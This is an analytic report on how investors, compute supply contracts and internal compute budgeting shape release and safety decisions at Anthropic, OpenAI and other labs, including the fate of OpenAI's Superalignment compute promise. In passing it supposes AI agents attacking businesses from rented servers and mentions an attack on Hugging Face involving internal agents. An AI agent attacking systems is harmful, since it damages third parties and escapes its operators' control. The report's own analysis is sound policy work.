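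Index funds could have a further reason for caution. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported that Anthropic was likely to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 soon after listing. Funds that track such an index would own Anthropic alongside many businesses that its models could damage. If a release added $20 billion to Anthropic's value and cost the other companies in the index $60 billion, these funds would lose money on the release, while a venture capital firm with most of its money in AI would gain. But the funds that might prefer caution have the weakest rights.

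Investors are probably most useful as critics of compute spending, because their own money is at risk and they can understand the numbers. They are much less reliable on releases, because they seldom see the safety tests and don't suffer most of the harm. A company that wants investors to scrutinize its spending without rushing its releases could give them detailed information about its largest compute commitments, and even a veto over them, while keeping release dates out of every funding condition.

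### Proving that an investor changed a decision

The fact that a decision pleases investors isn't evidence that they caused it. To show that they did, an outsider would need a record of what management planned beforehand, a specific demand from the investors, some means of enforcing it, and a change of plan that competition or new test results don't explain just as well. In OpenAI's restructuring, investors made specific demands and had a means of enforcing them, but the other two conditions are only partly met because management already wanted much of what the investors demanded. No public information shows that Amazon's $50 billion changed the date of any release.

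Board minutes and funding agreements would be the best evidence. Delaware lets shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, and lawsuits sometimes reveal the rest. A telling set of documents would be a board paper recommending a delay, a later message from an investor about a missed milestone, and then a second board paper without the delay.

Release dates are weaker evidence, but anyone can collect them. If Anthropic's launches start to cluster in the last weeks of each quarter, and did not before November 2026, quarterly expectations are a likely cause. OpenAI will remain private until at least 2027, so its launches over the same months can serve as a comparison.

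## Buying computing power from investors and rivals

Many of the companies that sell computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI also invest in them, resell their models or compete with them. Amazon, for example, has no votes at Anthropic and no director or observer on its board, and it may own at most 12% of the company, according to Mint's *Explained*. But Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud services by April 2036, even if it doesn't use them all. A contract of that size affects decisions about models for years.

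### What a contract decides in advance

Take-or-pay commitments probably have the most effect on releases. Suppose Tern agrees to pay a cloud company $4 billion a year for computing capacity for five years, then finishes a model that would use all of it and earn $3 billion a year. If Tern had not signed the contract, it would not sell the model, because it would lose $1 billion a year. But it now owes the $4 billion either way, so selling the model leaves it $3 billion a year better off than leaving the chips idle. A right to sublet would weaken this pressure. If Tern could rent out the chips for $2.5 billion a year, releasing the model would earn it only $0.5 billion a year more.

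An exclusivity clause requires the buyer to rent only from one supplier, or to sell its models only through that supplier's cloud. A right of first refusal is milder, requiring Tern to offer its existing supplier the order on the same terms before renting from anyone else. Competing suppliers then have little reason to prepare a serious bid, since they win only if the existing supplier declines.

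A short notice period helps whichever side can replace the other faster. Anthropic usually books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If a large supplier left on 90 days' notice, Anthropic could be short of capacity for nine months or more, unless it paid much higher short-term prices.

The type of chip matters because software written for one kind runs badly or not at all on another. Google's chips, called TPUs, are also harder for a buyer to sublet than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them, as Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA explained in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

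Cloud contracts usually also contain acceptable-use terms, which forbid activities such as breaking into other people's networks and let the supplier suspend customers who break the rules. If an AI company's agents attack a business from rented servers, the supplier may therefore have grounds to stop one of the company's training runs. That could be a useful safeguard, but it could also give a supplier with its own AI models a pretext for cutting off a competitor.

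Finally, a supplier may get access to the buyer's models, to resell them or use them in its own products. The best-known example is Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it first invested in 2019. In January 2025, as OpenAI announced its Stargate data centre project with SoftBank and Oracle, Microsoft exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in an agreement on 28 October 2025, in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Six days later, OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

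The purchase promise still has some of the effect of exclusivity, because OpenAI has little reason to rent computing power elsewhere if it must pay Microsoft for it anyway. The promised $250 billion equals about 38% of the $665 billion that OpenAI later expected to spend on compute over five years, but the companies did not say how many years OpenAI has to spend the $250 billion.

Microsoft also kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had built AGI. Previously, OpenAI's board could decide by itself whether the company had built AGI.

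A finding by the panel that OpenAI had reached AGI would also have ended OpenAI's duty to share its revenue with Microsoft, so the two companies had opposing interests in the decision. When they announced the panel, they named none of its members and published no test for AGI, so outsiders could not judge how well the panel would resist pressure from either company.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, although it still runs until 2032. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap. Because these payments no longer depend on how far its technology advances, OpenAI has lost its strongest financial reason to declare AGI early.

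A supplier with access to a model can also release it too soon. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review deployments, but in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users of its search engine in India before the board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in 2024, and Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it. A developer that licenses its models should get the right to order the licensee to stop deploying them, because otherwise it can only withdraw a model from its own servers.

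### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's filing describes eight large suppliers. The exit terms in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the amounts for Google and Microsoft are the later figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
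| Broadcom, for equipment with Google's TPUs | About $161.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to correct it |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it |
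| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | To May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale, a cloud company | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After a serious breach or missed targets for delivery or availability |
| Lambda, a cloud company | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time; otherwise after a serious breach or missed deadlines |
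| AMD | Probably over $20 billion, with no fixed commitment | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD commits a serious breach and fails to correct it |

The minimums are totals over the whole period. If Anthropic had used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe another $30 billion. The Google contract works the same way, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

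The SpaceX contract is unusual because either side can leave. SpaceX stated in its May 2026 prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month. After several amendments, the payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). So Elon Musk, whose company trains the competing Grok models, will be able to withdraw capacity that costs nearly as much as all the compute and infrastructure Anthropic used that quarter.

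Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) estimates that the contracts could end in late April and late June 2027 at the earliest. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the arrangement would stop in mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. He has good reason to continue, since SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year in customer payments. The exit right also helps Anthropic, which could drop these contracts during a long pause but would have to keep paying Google and Amazon.

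Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't easily cancel, but Anthropic depends on them for more than chips. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their clouds. All three also develop competing models, and Anthropic concedes in its filing that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. To depend on them less, it has written software that spreads its work across four families of chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). It has also started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners provide land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity.

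Anthropic commits so far ahead partly because it has run short of compute. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* recounts that in late 2025 the company was running out and had to limit free use of its products and raise some prices. It ran short again in the third quarter of 2026 and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Suppliers also want long commitments before they build. But the contracts move the risk of a wrong forecast from the supplier to the AI company, which may later want to slow down for reasons unrelated to demand.

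### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic left the total value of its contracts blank in its first public filing, so journalists added it up. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) counted $637 billion across seven contracts. On 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) explained.

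| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September | Six suppliers, from a confidential draft | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | October | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| $637 billion | October | The seven suppliers with stated dollar amounts | Kahawatungu |
| $782–807 billion | October | Those seven, plus AMD and an estimate for additional TPUs | Tom's Hardware |
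| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases through 2045 | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated | IBTimes UK |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the differences. The September total is the sum of Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), SpaceX ($84.5 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and AMD ($20 billion). Reuters reported that about 80% of the total was in contracts that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for regardless of use. Those are the contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which add up to $413.7 billion.

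By October, the SpaceX, Microsoft and Google contracts had grown and the list included Nscale and Lambda, bringing the total to $637 billion. Without Broadcom's leases, the total is about $476 billion, which probably explains the $475 billion that some accounts give. Adding at least $20 billion for AMD and $125–150 billion for additional TPUs to the $637 billion gives the range of $782–807 billion.

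Anthropic's own total is still larger, even though it excludes AMD and the additional TPUs because those deals have no fixed price. With Google's updated figure, the seven suppliers account for about $644 billion of it. The other $250 billion or so must come from contracts that the press has described less fully, such as a $50 billion deal with the data centre company Fluidstack that Muppidi and Huang mention. Leases for Anthropic Direct probably account for another part. UA.News puts five-year lease payments at $125.2 billion, though some of these may overlap with Broadcom's.

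UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Anthropic had only $55 billion of purchase commitments then, and its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon started in spring 2026. The figure may include contracts that Anthropic signed later.

Comparing these totals requires knowing whether they include payments that Anthropic might avoid. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is under contracts that can be terminated or that depend on unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding finance. The other $681.6 billion is fairly firm. Anthropic also expects to pay $150–175 billion under deals without a fixed price, which would bring its total spending to between $1.05 trillion and $1.07 trillion if everything went to plan.

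### How long could Anthropic afford a pause?

The figures from 2 November give a rough idea of how long Anthropic's money would last if it stopped releasing new models and lost a quarter of its revenue as customers moved to competitors.

The company's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. It must pay $69.8 billion for compute in the 12 months after 30 September. Its other costs are an estimated $18 billion a year. It reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion for the quarter, which leaves out certain expenses, so its adjusted costs were about $14.5 billion. Subtracting $10 billion for compute leaves $4.5 billion a quarter.

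Let s be the share of revenue that Anthropic loses. In the first year, the cash it uses up, in billions of dollars, is:

69.8 + 18 − (1 − s) × 67.8

If s is 25%, Anthropic's revenue falls to $50.9 billion and it uses up $36.9 billion in cash in the first year. Its payments then rise steeply, to about $116 billion a year, because $377.7 billion of the $447.5 billion it owes by the end of 2030 falls due in the three and a quarter years after the first. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would use up about $83 billion a year.

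It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, which added roughly $105 billion and brought the total to about $237 billion. The table shows how many months the money would last from October 2026 if revenue stayed at its reduced level.

| Revenue lost | Money before the listing | Money after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| None, but no growth | 32 months | 51 months |
| 25% | 26 months | 41 months |
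| 50% | 21 months | 34 months |
| All | 16 months | 25 months |

Anthropic could easily afford a short pause. Losing 25% of its revenue for three months would cost it about $4.2 billion, less than 2% of its money after the listing. Directors should not believe managers who claim that the company can't afford to hold back a dangerous model for three months.

In a pause of several years, Anthropic would run out of money after a little over four years unless its revenue grew, even if it kept every customer. From October 2027 it needs about $134 billion a year to cover its costs, about twice its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate. Its revenue was growing quickly when it listed. By the end of October it was running at about $81 billion a year, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Starting from that figure,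 Anthropic could withstand a 25% loss of revenue for 46 months instead of 41.

The 25% loss is an assumption. Customers could keep using the existing models, so revenue might hardly fall at first. If OpenAI and Google released much better models in the meantime, the loss could be larger. An industry-wide pause would cost each company less.

Other assumptions could also be wrong. Anthropic could save money by ending the SpaceX contract, and it would pay less commission to cloud companies if sales fell. It also has a $14.8 billion credit line. But the calculation leaves out interest on the Broadcom leases, the deals without a fixed price and any growth in other costs.

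The estimate of the first year's payments may also be too low. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion belongs to contracts with termination rights or unmet conditions. Anthropic will pay SpaceX more than that in two months, so it must have either treated most of the SpaceX payments as firm or left them out of the $69.8 billion. If it left them out, the first year could cost some $30 billion more, which would shorten the 41 months by about four.

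Lenders would also react before the money ran out. In March 2026 Anthropic agreed that it could pay some of its Broadcom leases with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, UA.News reported. The standard interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add $1.7 billion a year in interest, and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares worth $49 billion. A long enough pause could trigger both penalties, even if nobody who signed the agreement was thinking about safety.

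### When the supplier's money comes back as purchases

In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of it on their cloud services, according to Muppidi and Huang. Microsoft and Nvidia made a similar deal in November 2025. Microsoft planned to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's Azure, as tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reported. Critics call such deals circular financing.

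A chip supplier could buy $5 billion of Tern's shares, and Tern could spend the money on the supplier's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The two payments would cancel out, but the supplier would report $5 billion of sales and $2 billion of profit, and it would own shares worth $5 billion on paper. Those shares would be a good investment if Tern succeeded. If Tern failed, the supplier would have spent $3 billion making chips for a customer that paid only with the supplier's own money, and its reported sales would have misled its shareholders about demand.

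Suppose another supplier offers equally good chips for $4 billion. Tern would buy those if it had the cash, but if it can't raise money elsewhere, it has to accept the investment and the more expensive chips that come with it. Whether such a deal distorts Tern's decisions therefore depends on its other sources of money. Anthropic had few in 2023. Its listing gave it many more, and it told investors beforehand that going public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and funding. In saying so, it came close to admitting that suppliers' money had limited its choice.

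Commentators disagree partly because they look at different amounts. The deals can also be confusing because one company may have several roles. When Anthropic signed a contract worth about $35 billion with Lambda, Nvidia supplied the chips, held the lease on the data centre and owned part of Lambda, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal*. Money from one deal may help fund another, according to the article, so people who add up the announced amounts can count the same dollars twice.

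But the suppliers' investments are much smaller than Anthropic's purchases. Amazon has invested $13 billion so far, about 12% of what Anthropic must pay it. Microsoft's $5 billion is about 11% of its contract. Even Broadcom's notes, at their maximum, would cover only 26% of its leases. Anthropic has to get most of the money for these purchases from customers or other investors.

Suppliers also guarantee part of the financing for AI companies' equipment. In October 2026 a group of financial firms agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment will be sold, and Broadcom will cover any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion. Its total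 exposure could reach about $43 billion.

Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warned that these arrangements may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Both may be right. The guarantee makes it cheaper for Anthropic to choose Broadcom's equipment, and it gives Broadcom another reason to want Anthropic's sales to keep growing.

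The evidence for distortion is strongest for Anthropic's choice of supplier and weaker for how much compute it buys, because customers really were waiting for capacity. Releases face only indirect pressure, from the need to pay for everything. Amazon has agreed to provide $15 billion of financing in instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. This gives Anthropic a reason to build quickly, but not to launch a model by a certain date.

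### What the competition authorities found

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered the five companies to hand over information a year earlier. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained large stakes in the AI companies, some rights to share revenue, rights to be consulted, and some control and exclusivity rights. The AI companies had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The investors also received sensitive technical and business information.

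The staff saw three possible dangers. Other AI developers might find it harder to get compute and engineers, AI companies might find it more expensive to change supplier, and the cloud companies might learn things their competitors could not. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Their report is good evidence of the rights the contracts contained in those years, but it doesn't show that a cloud company used those rights to change a release date.

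The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether each partnership gave the cloud company enough influence to count as a merger. British law distinguishes material influence over a company's policy from control of the company. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for compute. The CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft's influence had risen to a higher level, so it closed the case. It added that this did not mean it had cleared the partnership.

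The CMA had already closed two cases about Anthropic. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership was outside its powers because Anthropic's business in Britain was too small. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

Anthropic's dependence on Google has changed greatly since 2024. It must now pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, and it plans to run much of its work on Google's chips, including those it leases through Broadcom. But it also has more suppliers and far more cash. A regulator who repeated the inquiry would have to estimate how quickly Anthropic could switch to other chips if Google made demands about Anthropic's models.

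## Dividing computing power inside the company

Anthropic books most of its compute so far ahead that the amount it can use in any one quarter is nearly fixed. Unless it pays extra for short-term capacity, giving one team more chip time leaves less for the others.

Five uses compete for a company's computing power. Serving customers brings in money almost at once. Final training runs produce the models the company will sell next. Before each final run, researchers carry out many experiments, some to test new ideas and some to reduce the risk that it fails. Safety researchers need chips to study how models misbehave and how people can keep control of them. Employees also give work to AI agents, which need the same chips as customers' requests. Limiting the computing power for internal agents also limits how many can run at once, which could help contain an incident like the attack on Hugging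 Face.

### Who decides

OpenAI's process is the best documented, because people who knew it described it to a journalist after a dispute over the safety team's computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company reviewed compute budgets every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could request extra "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the safety team that its requests had been refused, and other executives, including Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI may well have changed this process since then.

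Microsoft's chief executive and finance chief publicly defend to investors how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic, by contrast, does not disclose in its prospectus how it decides to divide its compute, which it treats as "a single, shared resource across all workloads," according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic divides some of its computing power differently depending on the time of day. In October 2025, Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, most of which served users. Anthropic trained models on some of the chips in the evening and paused the training during the day, when demand rose (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*).

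Google and Meta have to divide compute between their AI laboratories and much older businesses. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud division, which rents out chips and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Google DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommender systems, the software that chooses which content and ads people see. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems. Mark Zuckerberg has since promised Meta's new AI laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", so the laboratory's share has probably grown. These figures come from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI.

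Neither Google nor Meta publishes a procedure for settling conflicts between these uses. None of the five companies publishes how much computing power its safety researchers receive.

### A rule for a fixed total

Economists' rule for dividing a fixed resource is to make the last unit worth the same in every use. If the last unit of compute is worth $5 million in one use and would be worth $7 million in another, moving it gains the company $2 million.

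In symbols, let C be the total compute, xᵢ the amount that goes to use i, and Vᵢ(xᵢ) what that amount is worth to the company. The company wants to make V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) as large as possible, while x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = C. If each extra unit in a use is worth less than the one before, the best division satisfies:

V₁′(x₁) = V₂′(x₂) = … = Vₙ′(xₙ) = λ

Here Vᵢ′ is the value of the last unit of compute given to use i, and λ is the value these last units share, which is also the most the company should pay for one more unit. When Anthropic paid the higher prices for short-term capacity in 2026, it presumably thought additional compute was worth at least that much. The equation covers only uses that receive some compute, since a use whose first unit is worth less than λ gets none.

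Safety research can easily end up there. Suppose Tern has ten blocks of compute for next quarter. The table shows what each successive block would be worth, in millions of dollars.

| Use | 1st block | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 900 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Training and experiments | 1,000 | 850 | 650 | 550 | 450 | 350 |
| Safety research: value to Tern | 300 | 150 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
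| Safety research: value to everyone | 950 | 720 | 480 | 250 | 120 | 60 |

The last row adds the harm that the research would prevent for people outside Tern. Tern's managers count only the value to Tern, so they give five blocks to customers, five to training and experiments, and none to safety. The total value is $7 billion. The least valuable of those ten blocks earns $450 million, while the first safety block would earn Tern only $300 million. The managers could make this choice even if everyone at Tern sincerely thought safety mattered.

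If the managers counted the harm to outsiders, they would choose four blocks for customers, four for training and experiments, and two for safety. The total value to everyone would rise to $7.72 billion.

Tern could get the same result by guaranteeing safety research at least two blocks. It would give up a customer block worth $500 million and a training block worth $450 million in return for safety research worth $450 million, a net cost of $500 million. Outsiders would gain $1.22 billion.

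The cost depends on how scarce compute is:

| Blocks available | Value lost in other uses | Value to Tern of two safety blocks | Cost of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $750 million | $450 million | $300 million |
| 10 | $950 million | $450 million | $500 million |
| 8 | $1,150 million | $450 million | $700 million |

Managers will therefore most want to break the guarantee when a supplier delivers late or demand jumps. In this example, keeping it is still worthwhile in all three cases because outsiders gain more than Tern loses. But a guarantee can be too large. With ten blocks, a third safety block would be worth $480 million to everyone combined but would displace a training block worth $550 million.

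Instead of guaranteeing a minimum, Tern could add an estimate of the outside benefit to every safety request and let the requests compete. This would adapt better as circumstances changed, but someone would have to put a dollar figure on a disaster that may never happen. If the people making the estimate also wanted the chips for something else, they would probably choose a low figure. A guaranteed minimum is cruder but easier to check.

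The rule also assumes that the company can divide compute finely. A training run that needs four blocks may be worth nothing with three, so Tern would have to compare whole plans instead of single blocks. The value of compute also changes during the day. Anthropic's evening training fits the rule, since chips are worth less to customers when fewer customers are working. Safety experiments that can pause in the morning would likewise take little from customers if they ran at night.

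### What the spending figures show

The most detailed estimate of how a frontier company divides its computing power covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research compute cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which brought the total for research compute to $2 billion. It couldn't tell how OpenAI distinguished research from training, so it combined them into $5 billion of research and development.

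Epoch then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of calculations in each run and converted that into a cost. Aigazine, a website that relayed the results, puts the cost at $400 million for GPT-4.5 and $80 million for the rest. The remaining $4.5 billion or so paid for experiments, other research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs therefore used about a tenth of the research and development compute.

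This result holds even if the inputs are far off. If all three figures for GPT-4.5 were at the top of their ranges, its run would have cost $1.19 billion, and final runs would still account for only about a quarter of the $5 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax, a Chinese developer, is similar. Excluding its Hailuo video models, final runs used about 12% of the company's research and development compute in 2025, with a likely range of 6% to 24%.

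What the $4.5 billion bought is much less clear. Epoch calculated it by subtraction, so it includes failed runs, tests of good and bad ideas, and whatever safety research OpenAI did. The investor documents also relied on forecasts for the last months of 2024, and the inference figure presumably leaves out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

By this estimate, a board that approved only the large final runs would have had a say over about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Managers would have divided the rest through ordinary budgets.

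Anthropic's prospectus has better figures but fewer categories. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, so it took at most 27% of the compute, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimated that free use of Claude cost up to $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The total and the cost of serving customers come from the prospectus, but the rest is the reporter's estimate. The prospectus doesn't separate safety research or internal agents from other work.

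Anthropic had more customer demand than it could meet during this period, yet it used about two-thirds of its compute for other things. Each dollar it spent serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue on average. If an additional dollar had brought in only half as much, moving $1 billion of compute from research to customers would have raised revenue by $3.4 billion. Apparently, Anthropic either expected future models to be worth more than that or could not easily move the chips. Either way, a manager who wants to give safety researchers another $1 billion of compute has to justify it against uses with very high returns.

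OpenAI seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI reports that the company expected to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. OpenAI's total cloud compute spending for that year was reportedly $16 billion, so research and development would account for about 56%, down from about 70% in 2024. The two 2025 figures come from different sources, so the actual fall may be smaller or larger.

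### How much of the world's compute frontier companies use

A company can avoid some hard choices by getting more compute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, while other organisations used the rest. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power at that time, which Epoch converted into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s worldwide by then, but new chips take months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were working.

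Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three companies used an estimated 20% to 30% of the world's total. Google's and Meta's frontier laboratories used around another 15%, so all five together used less than half.

Epoch warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual work. The figure for Google and Meta is especially rough because Epoch assumed that each laboratory gets about half of its parent's compute. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute, yet Epoch could not say whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its compute internally.

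OpenAI and Anthropic can still increase their share of the world's computing power for a while. In an illustration by Epoch, the two start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than chip production, and giving more to one use would more often mean taking it from another.

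### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, led it. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to this effort over the following four years.

Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 other members. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its quarterly budgets provided far less, and executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

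The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, Sutskever's seat on the board that controlled the company had not been enough to get the team its compute.

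All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not respond to his questions, and no usage records are public. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were grateful for his work and set out an approach based more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. They may have refused the team chips because they thought its research was less useful than other safety work, or because they wanted the chips for products.

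It is easier to show that the team got little compute than that OpenAI broke its promise. According to one source, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table shows three interpretations the source mentioned, as percentages of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The exact numbers in the last row are illustrative.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Had OpenAI broken the promise by May 2024? |
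|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Yes, if the sources are right |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Only if the team was getting less than 5%, and its exact share is not public |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% | Not necessarily |

On the last reading, OpenAI could refuse most of the team's requests for three years and still claim to be keeping its promise. Once OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, the team could no longer receive the rest of the compute. OpenAI could still argue that other safety work counted, because it had promised the compute to an effort without defining which projects that effort included.

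The promise was also much smaller than it sounded because it covered only compute "secured to date". Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the first figure is close to what OpenAI had secured in July 2023, it promised the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, which would have been 5% of its compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. The promise was larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Still, OpenAI could have kept the promise in full while safety research's share of its compute fell sharply.

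### Microsoft's missing cloud growth

Companies rarely say what their division of compute costs them. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave some indication on 28 January 2026, when she discussed results for the last three months of 2025. Revenue from Azure and Microsoft's other cloud services had grown 39% in a year, or 38% after adjusting for exchange rates. Hood said growth "would have been over 40" percent if she had given Azure all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters, according to Microsoft's transcript.

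She said Microsoft first covered the growing use of its own AI products, such as M365 Copilot for office work and GitHub Copilot for programmers. It then gave compute to research and product development, and Azure got the remainder. Azure did not rely only on this remainder, however, because Microsoft had already sold some chips to large cloud customers for their whole useful life.

Chief executive Satya Nadella added that Microsoft wanted the set of products that would earn the most over the whole time customers stayed with them, and did not want to "maximize just one business". This applies the allocation rule to long-term profit. A chip that earns less this quarter in Copilot can still be well placed if it brings in a customer who stays for ten years, but investors have to trust Microsoft's estimate of what that customer will be worth.

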